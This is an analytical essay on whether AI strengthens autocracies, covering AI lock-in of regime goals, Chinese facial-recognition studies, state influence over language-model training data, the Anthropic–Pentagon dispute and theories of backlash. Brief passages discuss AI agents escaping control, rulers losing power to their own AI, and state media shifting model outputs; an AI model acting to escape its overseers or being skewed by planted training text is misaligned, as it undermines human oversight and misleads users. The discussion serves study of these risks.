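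AI would not remove the danger of defeat from outside, and it could increase that danger if a regime's rivals had better AI. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, survived an uprising and years of civil war with Russian and Iranian help. In late 2024, with both allies occupied elsewhere, rebels overthrew him in less than two weeks because much of his army would not fight. Closer surveillance of the population would probably not have saved him, although an army of machines might have.

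The risk of economic failure is harder to judge. A ruler with a productive AI economy could keep paying his forces even if most of his subjects were poor. But he would depend on chips and equipment that few countries can make, so foreign governments could pressure him by withholding them. And if his claim to rule rested on rising living standards, mass unemployment would undermine it.

### Caplan on succession

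The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that totalitarian regimes have withstood pressure from below but struggled to survive changes of leader. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, the successors of Stalin and Mao chose to relax the most extreme controls. A totalitarian system needs every new leader to be committed to it, and sooner or later one will have doubts. The existence of freer countries makes this more likely, since leaders can see that people there live better.

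Caplan therefore worried about life extension, which would postpone the succession; genetic screening, which a government could use to breed obedience; and world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison. He put the chance at 5 percent that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He raised this to 25 percent if the world came under one government, and lowered it to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall. He admitted that these were guesses, but the gap between them shows how much his fear depends on a single regime ruling everywhere.

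North Korea is some evidence against his view. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice without giving up much control, so a determined dynasty can survive a succession even without advanced AI.

### The argument that AI could preserve a regime's goals

AI might solve the problem of succession without extending any ruler's life. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It argues that an institution built from such AI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

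The argument that an autocracy could use AI to last indefinitely begins with storing its founder's goals. A founder can leave a constitution, but his successors have to interpret it. An AI system could keep a detailed model of his values and use it to give mostly clear judgements about situations he never imagined. Digital error correction would stop the model from decaying, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

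The institution would then need workers who stayed faithful to those goals. Human officials also want money, status and safety, but developers could test AI workers in simulated crises before trusting them with real ones. An AI that keeps learning might still change its values, so the institution could use a fresh copy of the original for important decisions. It could also brief several copies in different ways and take a majority vote. A very cautious institution might even halt progress in philosophy or technology to prevent awkward questions from arising.

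Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it already had uncontested economic and military dominance, it would have the resources to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival army or weapons of mass destruction.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible but don't estimate how likely it is. Developers would have to learn to prevent misalignment. The autocracy would also need dominance over the whole world, or an agreement among most of its economic and military powers. One autocracy among several rivals would not meet that second condition, however obedient its AI systems were. A ruler would also have to want an institution that he might be unable to change later, and *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that almost nobody may want this.

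The proposed protection against changing values, majority votes among copies of an AI system, could also fail. Voting corrects random errors, but the copies could all have the same flaw and agree on the wrong answer. The institution would then preserve that flaw along with its goals.

### How long would a regime survive?

Even without lock-in, AI might make collapse less likely in any given year. If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A regime with a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse has about an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 years. Lowering the yearly chance to 0.5 percent raises the chance of lasting 50 years to about 78 percent, and the average lifetime from 20 years to 200.

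Svolik's counts can give a rough idea of which causes matter most. Suppose a regime starts with a 5 percent chance of collapse each year, and each cause accounts for the same share of that risk as it does of leaders' removals in his data. The table shows the effect of eliminating some of these causes entirely.

| Causes that AI removes | Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
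| None | 5% | 8% |
| Uprisings and public pressure | 4.0% | 13% |
| Removal by insiders | 1.6% | 44% |
| All of these | 0.6% | 74% |

On these assumptions, stopping every coup would help the regime far more than stopping every uprising. But coups have become rarer since most of Svolik's cases occurred, so data from recent decades would give uprisings more weight. A regime that avoids collapse from one cause may also fall to another soon afterward.

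Even with a 0.5 percent yearly risk of falling, a regime would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. For a 50 percent chance, its yearly risk would have to be about 0.07 percent, or roughly one in 1,400.

A constant, independent yearly risk of collapse is a strong assumption, because the risk falls as a ruler becomes established and jumps when he dies. A regime with a 0.5 percent risk in each of 49 ordinary years and a 40 percent risk in one year of disputed succession has about a 47 percent chance of lasting 50 years. If the risk were 0.5 percent every year, that chance would be about 78 percent.

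The risk may also change with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Those years could be exceptionally dangerous for a regime, but a regime that emerged with a decisive lead over its rivals might be much safer afterwards.

Regimes also do not collapse independently of each other. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months of one another in 1989. Widespread use of AI could similarly link the institutions of a single state. If the police, the army and the tax office all ran on one model, a hidden flaw or a successful hack could disable them all at once, and a regime that had looked stable for decades might fail within a week.

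Nobody knows the yearly risk of collapse for a regime of this kind, and that uncertainty makes long survival more likely than an average risk suggests. If risks of 5 percent and 0.5 percent are equally plausible, the chance of lasting 50 years is about 43 percent, compared with only 25 percent if the risk is set at their average of 2.75 percent. If the regime did last 50 years, the odds would be about ten to one that its yearly risk was 0.5 percent.

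### What frightened people don't tell a ruler

A ruler who punishes bad news hears less of it. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can tell who really supports him. Bad information can also ruin policy. During China's Great Leap Forward in the late 1950s, local officials reported greatly inflated harvests. The government took grain on the basis of those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

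In "Spirals of Delusion" (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make this worse. Elections, a free press and open argument help democracies correct their mistakes. An autocrat who relied on data instead would get much of it from people who censor themselves and officials who want to please him. A model trained on that data would repeat their distortions, but its findings would appear neutral. The government would act on those findings, and people would change what they said and did to suit the new policy, producing more data that seemed to confirm the model. The ruler could grow more confident as he became less well informed, which might make him more dangerous to himself and to other countries.

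But AI doesn't have to rely on what people tell the government. It can analyse purchases, travel, electricity use and private messages, which are harder to fake than a report or a survey answer. A ruler can compare a province's claimed growth with satellite images of its lights at night. China's pollution data are good evidence that this can work. "Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?" (Greenstone et al., 2022) found that when the government automated air monitors, so that local officials no longer controlled the readings, reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35 percent. The central government had been getting false figures, which fairly simple machines corrected.

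But people, unlike air pollution, can react to being measured. Those who know that a system reads their messages will write different ones, and officials who know which numbers matter will find new ways to make them look better. Monitoring also shows how people behave under the present government, which may be a poor guide to what they would do if they thought it was about to fall. Chenoweth points out that observers considered Omar al-Bashir's rule in Sudan resilient until a mass movement toppled it in 2019, and only then decided that it had been weak. Better monitoring should therefore help a ruler detect false harvest reports more than it helps him predict a revolution. It won't help with either if he ignores the results or his staff are afraid to pass them on.

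### Could AI make autocrats less secure?

Scott Veitch, a legal philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people through threats and loyalty, but neither works on autonomous AI agents, which act without step-by-step human direction. An agent can copy itself or move across a border, nobody can imprison it, and it only simulates devotion to the party. Veitch also argues that AI reduces the value of human labour, so the regime has to use machines it can't discipline to manage a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens.

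The point about redundant citizens is stronger, since it requires only that AI replace many workers, although a regime with reliable machines might be able to suppress those workers. The claim about discipline is less convincing. A government doesn't need to frighten an AI system that its engineers can retrain or switch off, and simulated loyalty is enough for a dictator as long as the system keeps obeying. Veitch's argument applies mainly to agents that have already escaped control, and he offers no case of an autocracy that AI has weakened in this way.

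His disagreement with *AGI and Lock-in* is therefore largely about whether people can control very capable AI. If they can, a ruler might avoid both coups and successions. Otherwise, he may lose power to his own AI systems, which would end his rule without returning power to the people he governed.

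## What happens when governments use AI for political control?

The AI that governments use today is far weaker than the systems described in *AGI and Lock-in*. Most of it recognises faces or searches large databases. Researchers have begun to measure its effects, and the best data come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether unrest leads local officials in China to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases then reduce unrest, and how the contracts affect the companies that win them.

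### Facial recognition and unrest in China

To measure unrest, Beraja and colleagues used GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands (for aid or a change of policy, for instance) and threats (such as a boycott). They also searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with the country's 7,837 facial-recognition companies. Police and other public security agencies had signed 28,023 of these deals. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

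The study compares prefectures, which usually consist of a city and the countryside around it. Their public security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Based on the paper's summary statistics, roughly 18 extra events were followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts, in prefectures that averaged 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest and the effect faded in later quarters, so officials seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

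This doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases. A fast-growing city might have more protests and also more money for police technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate unrest that was unrelated to a city's politics or budget. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that people blame on the government. They used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 daily weather measurements best predicted local unrest, allowing the weather to matter more on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then estimated how much unrest the weather alone would produce in each prefecture and checked whether purchases rose after this weather-driven unrest.

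Purchases rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, more than the first estimate. But the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24. The method also assumes that weather affects purchases only through unrest. Storms can also reduce local incomes and tax revenue, but accounting for both did not change the result.

It was harder to test whether the AI worked, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most AI. Beraja and colleagues used the weather again and found that weather that encourages unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with more cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras without AI did not reduce unrest. The reductions of a quarter and a half apply to the effect of the weather, not to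 total unrest. AI reduced unrest when the weather encouraged it, but made no substantial difference when the weather discouraged it.

This second finding is weaker than the first because officials chose how much AI to buy, though not the weather. Cities that bought a lot may also have become more repressive in other ways. AI bought by schools, hospitals and state banks had no such effect on unrest, so general enthusiasm for technology doesn't explain the result. Neither does past unrest or the number of police hired. More informers or stricter censorship might still explain some of it. The simplest estimate is also statistically significant only by a lenient standard, though it meets the usual standard when adjusted for population.

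A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers (the size of the fall is in the paper's online appendix), and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is some evidence that AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs. But the police still needed staff to interpret the results and make arrests, so the AI was far from replacing them.

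The companies gained as well. Beraja and colleagues studied firms that won their first public security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers such as shops. The contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a firm would start exporting. Government spending on repression can therefore fund better AI, which then makes repression easier. The researchers inferred the political motive from the timing, since the contracts include no stated motive.

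The researchers explicitly do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its success in AI. Their data on unrest are also limited because they come from news reports, and Chinese authorities control the press. The researchers argue that censors usually leave reports of local unrest alone, and the paper's counts closely match those of Radio Free Asia. But if surveillance made witnesses afraid to talk to journalists, reported unrest would fall by more than actual unrest. The software that extracts data from news reports can also make errors.

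The main analysis excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 percent of public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. It therefore describes ordinary Chinese cities better than it describes Xinjiang, where repression has been harshest.

### How surveillance changes repression

For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang and connected to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data from checkpoints, cameras and official records. The app prompted officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity, avoiding the neighbours or leaving home by the back door. Officers questioned these people and entered their answers, adding to the system's data. In 2020, Human Rights Watch described a leaked list of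 more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had flagged.

This is much better evidence than Amodei's half sentence on the Uyghurs, but it doesn't show that advanced technology was essential. Many of the app's rules were simple, such as telling police to investigate when a car's driver was not its registered owner. An ordinary database could do that. The government had also decided to detain people on a huge scale, and it had enough police to visit them at home.

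Surveillance can also affect people whom the police never visit. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu starts from the dictator's dilemma, in which a ruler can't tell who opposes him. Such a ruler can reduce the number of people who want to rebel by offering everyone concessions, such as more spending on public services. But this is expensive, and much of the money goes to people who were never a threat. Surveillance identifies the determined opponents, so the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

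Xu tested this in Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance at different times, comparing changes in counties that had it with changes in those that did not. Governments that adopted surveillance spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have changed in similar ways, and not all of the surveillance systems used AI. Still, the result suggests that when a government can identify protesters, people who never protest can end up with fewer public goods.

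Anita Gohdes's *Repression Technology* (2020) studies a more violent case, the Syrian civil war. The government could leave the internet on to collect intelligence, or turn it off to make it harder for opponents to organise. Gohdes used software to classify records of killings by whether the victims appeared to have been specific targets. Areas with better internet access had more targeted killings, while areas with little access had more indiscriminate violence. This doesn't prove that internet access itself changed the violence. The government controlled both the internet and the army, and might have cut access because it was about to shell an area.

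Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases for a 2023 investigation and found that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. Police stopped some people in the Moscow metro before they reached a demonstration. When police prevent a protest this way, news databases have little to record, which is another reason to be cautious about counts of unrest. The tactic may also anger people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

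### Who buys surveillance AI from abroad?

Undemocratic countries that can't build leading AI models worry Amodei less, but they can still buy surveillance systems. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists as *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in US AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

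The importing countries' political institutions tended to weaken at around the same time. The technology may have helped their rulers gain power, or rulers who were already dismantling democracy may have sought it out. It is hard to tell which from lists of export deals. The data on exports in *AI-tocracy*, for example, came from press releases, news reports and a bibliography compiled for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. These sources leave out secret deals, and even for known contracts they often don't show whether the system worked or whom the police used it against.

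Suppliers outside China also matter. Reuters found that companies behind Moscow's surveillance system had used American chips to develop their software. A ban on sales of finished surveillance systems would not have covered those chips.

### State influence over language models

Governments can influence what language models tell their users. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models the same political questions. The Chinese models refused to answer much more often and gave shorter or less accurate answers when they did reply.

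Censorship can also affect models whose developers never agreed to it. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained language software on the censored Baidu Baike and on the uncensored Chinese-language Wikipedia. The software trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with more negative terms than the software trained on Wikipedia did. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues extended this work to current models in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They found Chinese state media in training data and showed that further training on this material made an open model more favourable to China's leaders. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China when asked in Chinese than in English.

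A government could therefore influence a foreign company's model by publishing a lot of text and suppressing the alternatives. These experiments don't show how much the model's answers change people's political views, especially in countries where people already hear the official position everywhere else.

Democratic governments can also pressure AI companies. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and showed "ideological neutrality". Officials get to interpret what neutrality means. The order applies to government purchases, whereas China's rules apply to services for the whole public. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

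### Language models in the hands of security services

AI companies' reports on misuse contain some of the best evidence of how security services use language models. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on the code and sales material for a tool to monitor social media. According to the sales material, the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. In October, OpenAI said a user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and other people classed as high-risk. In February 2026, it reported that the user of an account connected to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to intimidate critics abroad, in which operators had pretended to be US immigration officials.

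These cases show people using a chatbot for office work that supports repression. They don't show that the model chose the targets or that the proposed systems were built. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish and has to guess who is behind an account. It can't see what security services do with Chinese models or with open models on their own computers, and a competent service would probably prefer those for secret work. The reports therefore probably miss most such use.

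One example from a democracy appears in Judge Sara Ellis's November 2025 opinion on immigration agents' use of force in Chicago. She noted that body-camera footage showed an agent giving ChatGPT a short description and some images and asking it to write his account of an incident. She thought this further damaged the credibility of such reports. Courts and supervisors rely on these reports to hold officers to account, and when an agent leaves something out, a model can only fill the gap with plausible detail.

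### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies and autocracies share some of the features that make AI useful for repression. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including the Xinjiang platform, Moscow's facial recognition, vans with facial-recognition cameras in Britain and number-plate readers in the United States. They found that agencies under both types of government reused administrative data for policing, that regulation had gaps, and that staff often ignored the rules meant to keep a person in charge. They had expected large differences between the two. When several companies and agencies shared a system, it was also unclear who was responsible for it.

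However, Sania and colleagues selected only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or the control of information, so their six cases can't show how common abuse is in democracies. They also set aside differences in scale and impact. For example, a British police van and the Xinjiang platform may have similar design flaws, but only the Xinjiang platform helped to fill detention camps.

In the United States, agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. But apps collect location data too, which data brokers sell. Government agencies have taken the view that the ruling doesn't apply to data anyone can buy. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that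 such data could identify everyone who attended a protest. As with the recorded conversations in Amodei's example, AI could let an agency analyse far more of these records than its staff could read.

The US government has adopted these tools most visibly in immigration enforcement. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for deportation and track whether they leave. Agents also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 on court testimony that the app had given two different names for one detained woman.

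Immigration enforcement becomes political control when the government targets people for their opinions. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search for foreign students who appeared to support Hamas and cancel their visas. Six months later, Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. But the trial showed that officials relied heavily on human analysts, who worked through a list of about 5,000 names taken mostly from a website that profiles critics of Israel. The government targeted protesters with little help from AI, and better AI would mainly let it examine far more people.

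### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about whether a company could forbid such uses in advance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

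On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to comply. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The judge later pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

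Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law had not been written with this in mind. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose.

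If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed about very little that the military planned to do. But if an agency may lawfully buy millions of Americans' location records and have AI analyse them, a contract for "all lawful uses" permits it, even though many people would call it mass surveillance. In early March, OpenAI announced that it had added language to its Pentagon contract against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Anthropic's bans were also weaker than they sound, because they existed only in the contract and the company could neither see nor stop what the department did with Claude.

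On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth's department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued on 9 March in both California and Washington, D.C., because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, provisionally on 26 March and in a final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She saw no sign that officials feared sabotage, since they had continued to negotiate with Anthropic after calling it a threat. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to impose these wider penalties.

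The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation, and did not think this second law required a supplier to have hostile intentions. The majority cited an occasion when Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the department's claim that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

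The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it was retaliating against criticism, whereas the appeals court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The difference matters for any company that wants to limit how governments use its AI, because the Constitution gives it some protection under Lin's reading, but under the appeals court's reading a refusal to sell on the government's terms can itself be grounds for exclusion.

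On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation, but the department can still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts.

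The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic has said were its only concerns, and Lin's account of the negotiations supports the company on this point.

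None of these rulings found that anyone had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and neither court decided whether that would be legal. Although the dispute is often cited as a case of AI surveillance, it is better evidence of how much power a supplier has. The government found a replacement within hours, yet it required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, and the military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. A company's refusal can therefore cause a government real inconvenience for a while, but it can't substitute for a law that limits surveillance no matter which company supplies the AI.

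### What democracy indices can show

If AI were already making governments more authoritarian, the effect might appear in international measures of democracy. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden asks thousands of experts to rate countries' elections, courts, media and other institutions, and combines their answers statistically. Freedom House, an American organisation, has analysts score each country's political rights and civil liberties out of 100.

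V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over 20 years that autocracies had been in the majority. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* recorded the nineteenth consecutive year of falling global freedom. That decline began in about 2006, years before Chinese police started buying facial recognition in large quantities and before ChatGPT was released. AI therefore can't have started the decline, although it may have made it worse.

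V-Dem's democracy scores don't show why a country became less democratic. V-Dem asks its experts whether governments monitor political content on social media, but not whether they use AI to do it. Its 2026 report no longer classified the United States as a liberal democracy after a steep fall in 2025, the same year that ICE bought ImmigrationOS. V-Dem attributed the fall mainly to the concentration of power in the presidency and the weakness of Congress. A chart of AI spending against democracy scores would show spending rising as the score fell, even if the spending had not contributed to the fall.

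The indices are also bad at measuring change in countries that are already very repressive. China's Freedom House score fell only six points, from 15 out of 100 in the 2017 edition to 9 in the 2021 edition, even though those years included mass detention in Xinjiang and the end of presidential term limits. A score that low has little room to fall further if surveillance improves.

Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined overall. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that these indicators miss many of the ways modern leaders weaken democracy. AI surveillance would be particularly easy to miss,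 because a government that quietly monitors its opponents can still hold elections and may even lose some.

Freedom House comes closer to measuring AI in its separate reports on internet freedom. The 2023 edition found that people had used generative AI to smear opponents or influence political debate in at least 16 countries. This shows how widely the technology had spread, but not whether it changed anyone's vote or kept a ruler in office. To find that out, researchers would need to know when each city or agency began using a system and how results there compared with those in similar places without it. *AI-tocracy* and Xu's study of Chinese counties had data of that kind, but one score per country per year is too coarse.

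## Why might AI provoke a backlash, and when would it cause instability?

As Wilkins reports in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode*, the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argued in 2026 that AI creates conditions in which political violence has historically begun. He thinks this could happen even if no violent group uses the technology. He sorts grievances into three domains: the economy, the power of the state and other institutions, and personal and social life.

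### What people might hold against AI

The most obvious economic grievance is losing a job to software. The worker loses an income and may also find that a skill that took ten years to learn now has little market value. People who keep their jobs can resent AI too. When Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American companies that use its models, one department head said he checked every morning how much each employee had worked per hour, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) ("They don't fire you, they just don't hire you").

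Much of the profit from AI goes to a few companies with famous owners, which gives people someone to be angry with. Data centres also cause local resentment, because nearby towns may face higher electricity prices and water shortages while most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. In Virginia, data centres use up to 26 percent of the state's electricity. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) partly credits data centres for the 95,000 jobs that American construction firms added in the first ten months of 2026, but most of those jobs end when the building is finished.

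In the institutional domain, people may resent automated decisions about benefits, policing or immigration that they can't effectively contest. They may also conclude that AI companies have avoided regulation by lobbying. Veilleux-Lepage also puts fear of catastrophe in this domain, because it depends on believing that governments won't act in time. This fear is unusual because the harm hasn't happened yet. Severance pay or cheaper electricity won't satisfy someone who expects AI to kill everyone. People can believe this without a conspiracy theory, since the heads of AI companies have given similar warnings. Most people who share the fear respond with research, lobbying or peaceful protest.

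Personal grievances can come from loneliness, losing an identity tied to one's work, or direct injury. In 2024, a 14-year-old boy killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot. Parents and partners can also hold these grievances on behalf of the person affected.

### Harm with nobody to blame

Veilleux-Lepage's main addition to older theories is the accountability gap, which exists when an AI-mediated decision harms someone and no identifiable person appears responsible. Between 2013 and 2015, for example, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case.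 The state then demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong.

Suppose one of these claimants wants to know who accused her of fraud. Legislators set the penalty, managers bought the software and contractors wrote it, but none of them decided that she had committed fraud. The clerk on the phone can only read out what is on the screen. She tries to appeal, but the deadline has passed and she can't afford a lawyer. Veilleux-Lepage expects some people in this position to turn their anger on whatever visibly represents the system, such as an executive, a local politician or a data centre. If the best-known targets have guards, he expects the danger to shift to people without them.

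In Michigan, the claimants sued. The state stopped making fraud findings without human review, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. This took years, but the claimants could seek a remedy outside the agency that had wronged them.

MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules, so an accountability gap doesn't require modern AI. It doesn't require a computer either. In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer facing eviction asks whom he should shoot. The tractor driver explains that his orders come from the bank, which gets its orders from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot. AI could make this problem much more common, but Veilleux-Lepage overstates the difference when he treats the gap as specific to AI.

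The gap might also discourage action. People mobilise more readily when they can name a culprit, so those who can't may give up instead of choosing a substitute. Veilleux-Lepage can't settle which response is more likely, because he builds his theoretical framework from historical analogies and a few recent cases and doesn't test it on representative data. He says it doesn't predict when or how often violence will happen.

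### Why grievance rarely leads to violence

Hundreds of millions of people have some of these grievances, yet Veilleux-Lepage counts fewer than a handful of alleged attackers. He therefore claims that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence, but that something else has to turn it into action.

Most people think political violence is wrong, and attackers risk prison or death. People also have easier options, such as voting, complaining or looking for another job. Even peaceful protest takes effort that many people would rather leave to others. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a group gets what it wants, everyone in it benefits, including those who did nothing. If residents stop a data centre from being built, neighbours who stayed at home also avoid the noise.

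The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguish radical opinions from radical acts. Most people who approve of violence never commit any, and some people join a violent group because of a friend or for excitement, without first sharing its opinions. Measures of public anger are therefore poor predictors of attacks. Still, if one in a million out of 100 million angry people became violent, there would be 100 attackers. That would frighten AI researchers and local officials, but it wouldn't mean that a country was close to breaking down.

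### What theories of protest imply about AI

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), Ted Robert Gurr argued that relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get, makes them angry. The gap can open when people lose what they had, when their hopes rise but their circumstances stay the same, or when their hopes have been rising and their circumstances suddenly get worse. Each could happen with AI. An accountant might lose her career. A warehouse worker might hear for years about coming abundance and see none of it. A student might borrow money for a degree and graduate just as companies stop hiring.

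On this theory, the angriest people need not be the poorest, and AI could make a country richer and its people angrier at the same time. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor (2012) found some support for this in work on the Arab Spring. People whose incomes were low for their education were more likely to take part in activities such as demonstrations. But hardship alone is a poor predictor of unrest. David Snyder and Charles Tilly (1972) found that changes in hardship did not explain when collective violence rose and fell in France between 1830 and 1960.

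In their theory of resource mobilisation, John McCarthy and Mayer Zald (1977) argued that almost every society contains enough discontent to supply a protest movement, and that whether one forms depends on whether people have the money, time, leaders and organisations to act on it. This implies that the groups AI hurts most may not fight it hardest. Dockworkers and screenwriters have unions and can stop work that their employers need. Graduates who each failed to get a different job share no workplace and have no labour to withhold. AI can make organising easier by drafting leaflets or legal complaints, but it also weakens strikes if it can do the strikers' jobs.

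Political opportunity theory explains protest by how the government responds to it. Peter Eisinger (1973) compared protest in 43 American cities and found the most in cities that were neither fully open nor fully closed to it. People don't need to protest when officials listen readily, and they mostly stay quiet when protest is hopeless or very dangerous. A government that holds hearings on data centres and then ignores them might therefore face more protest than one that holds none. Later scholars added that movements grow when elites are divided, because each side looks for allies among the public.

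### Conditions for instability

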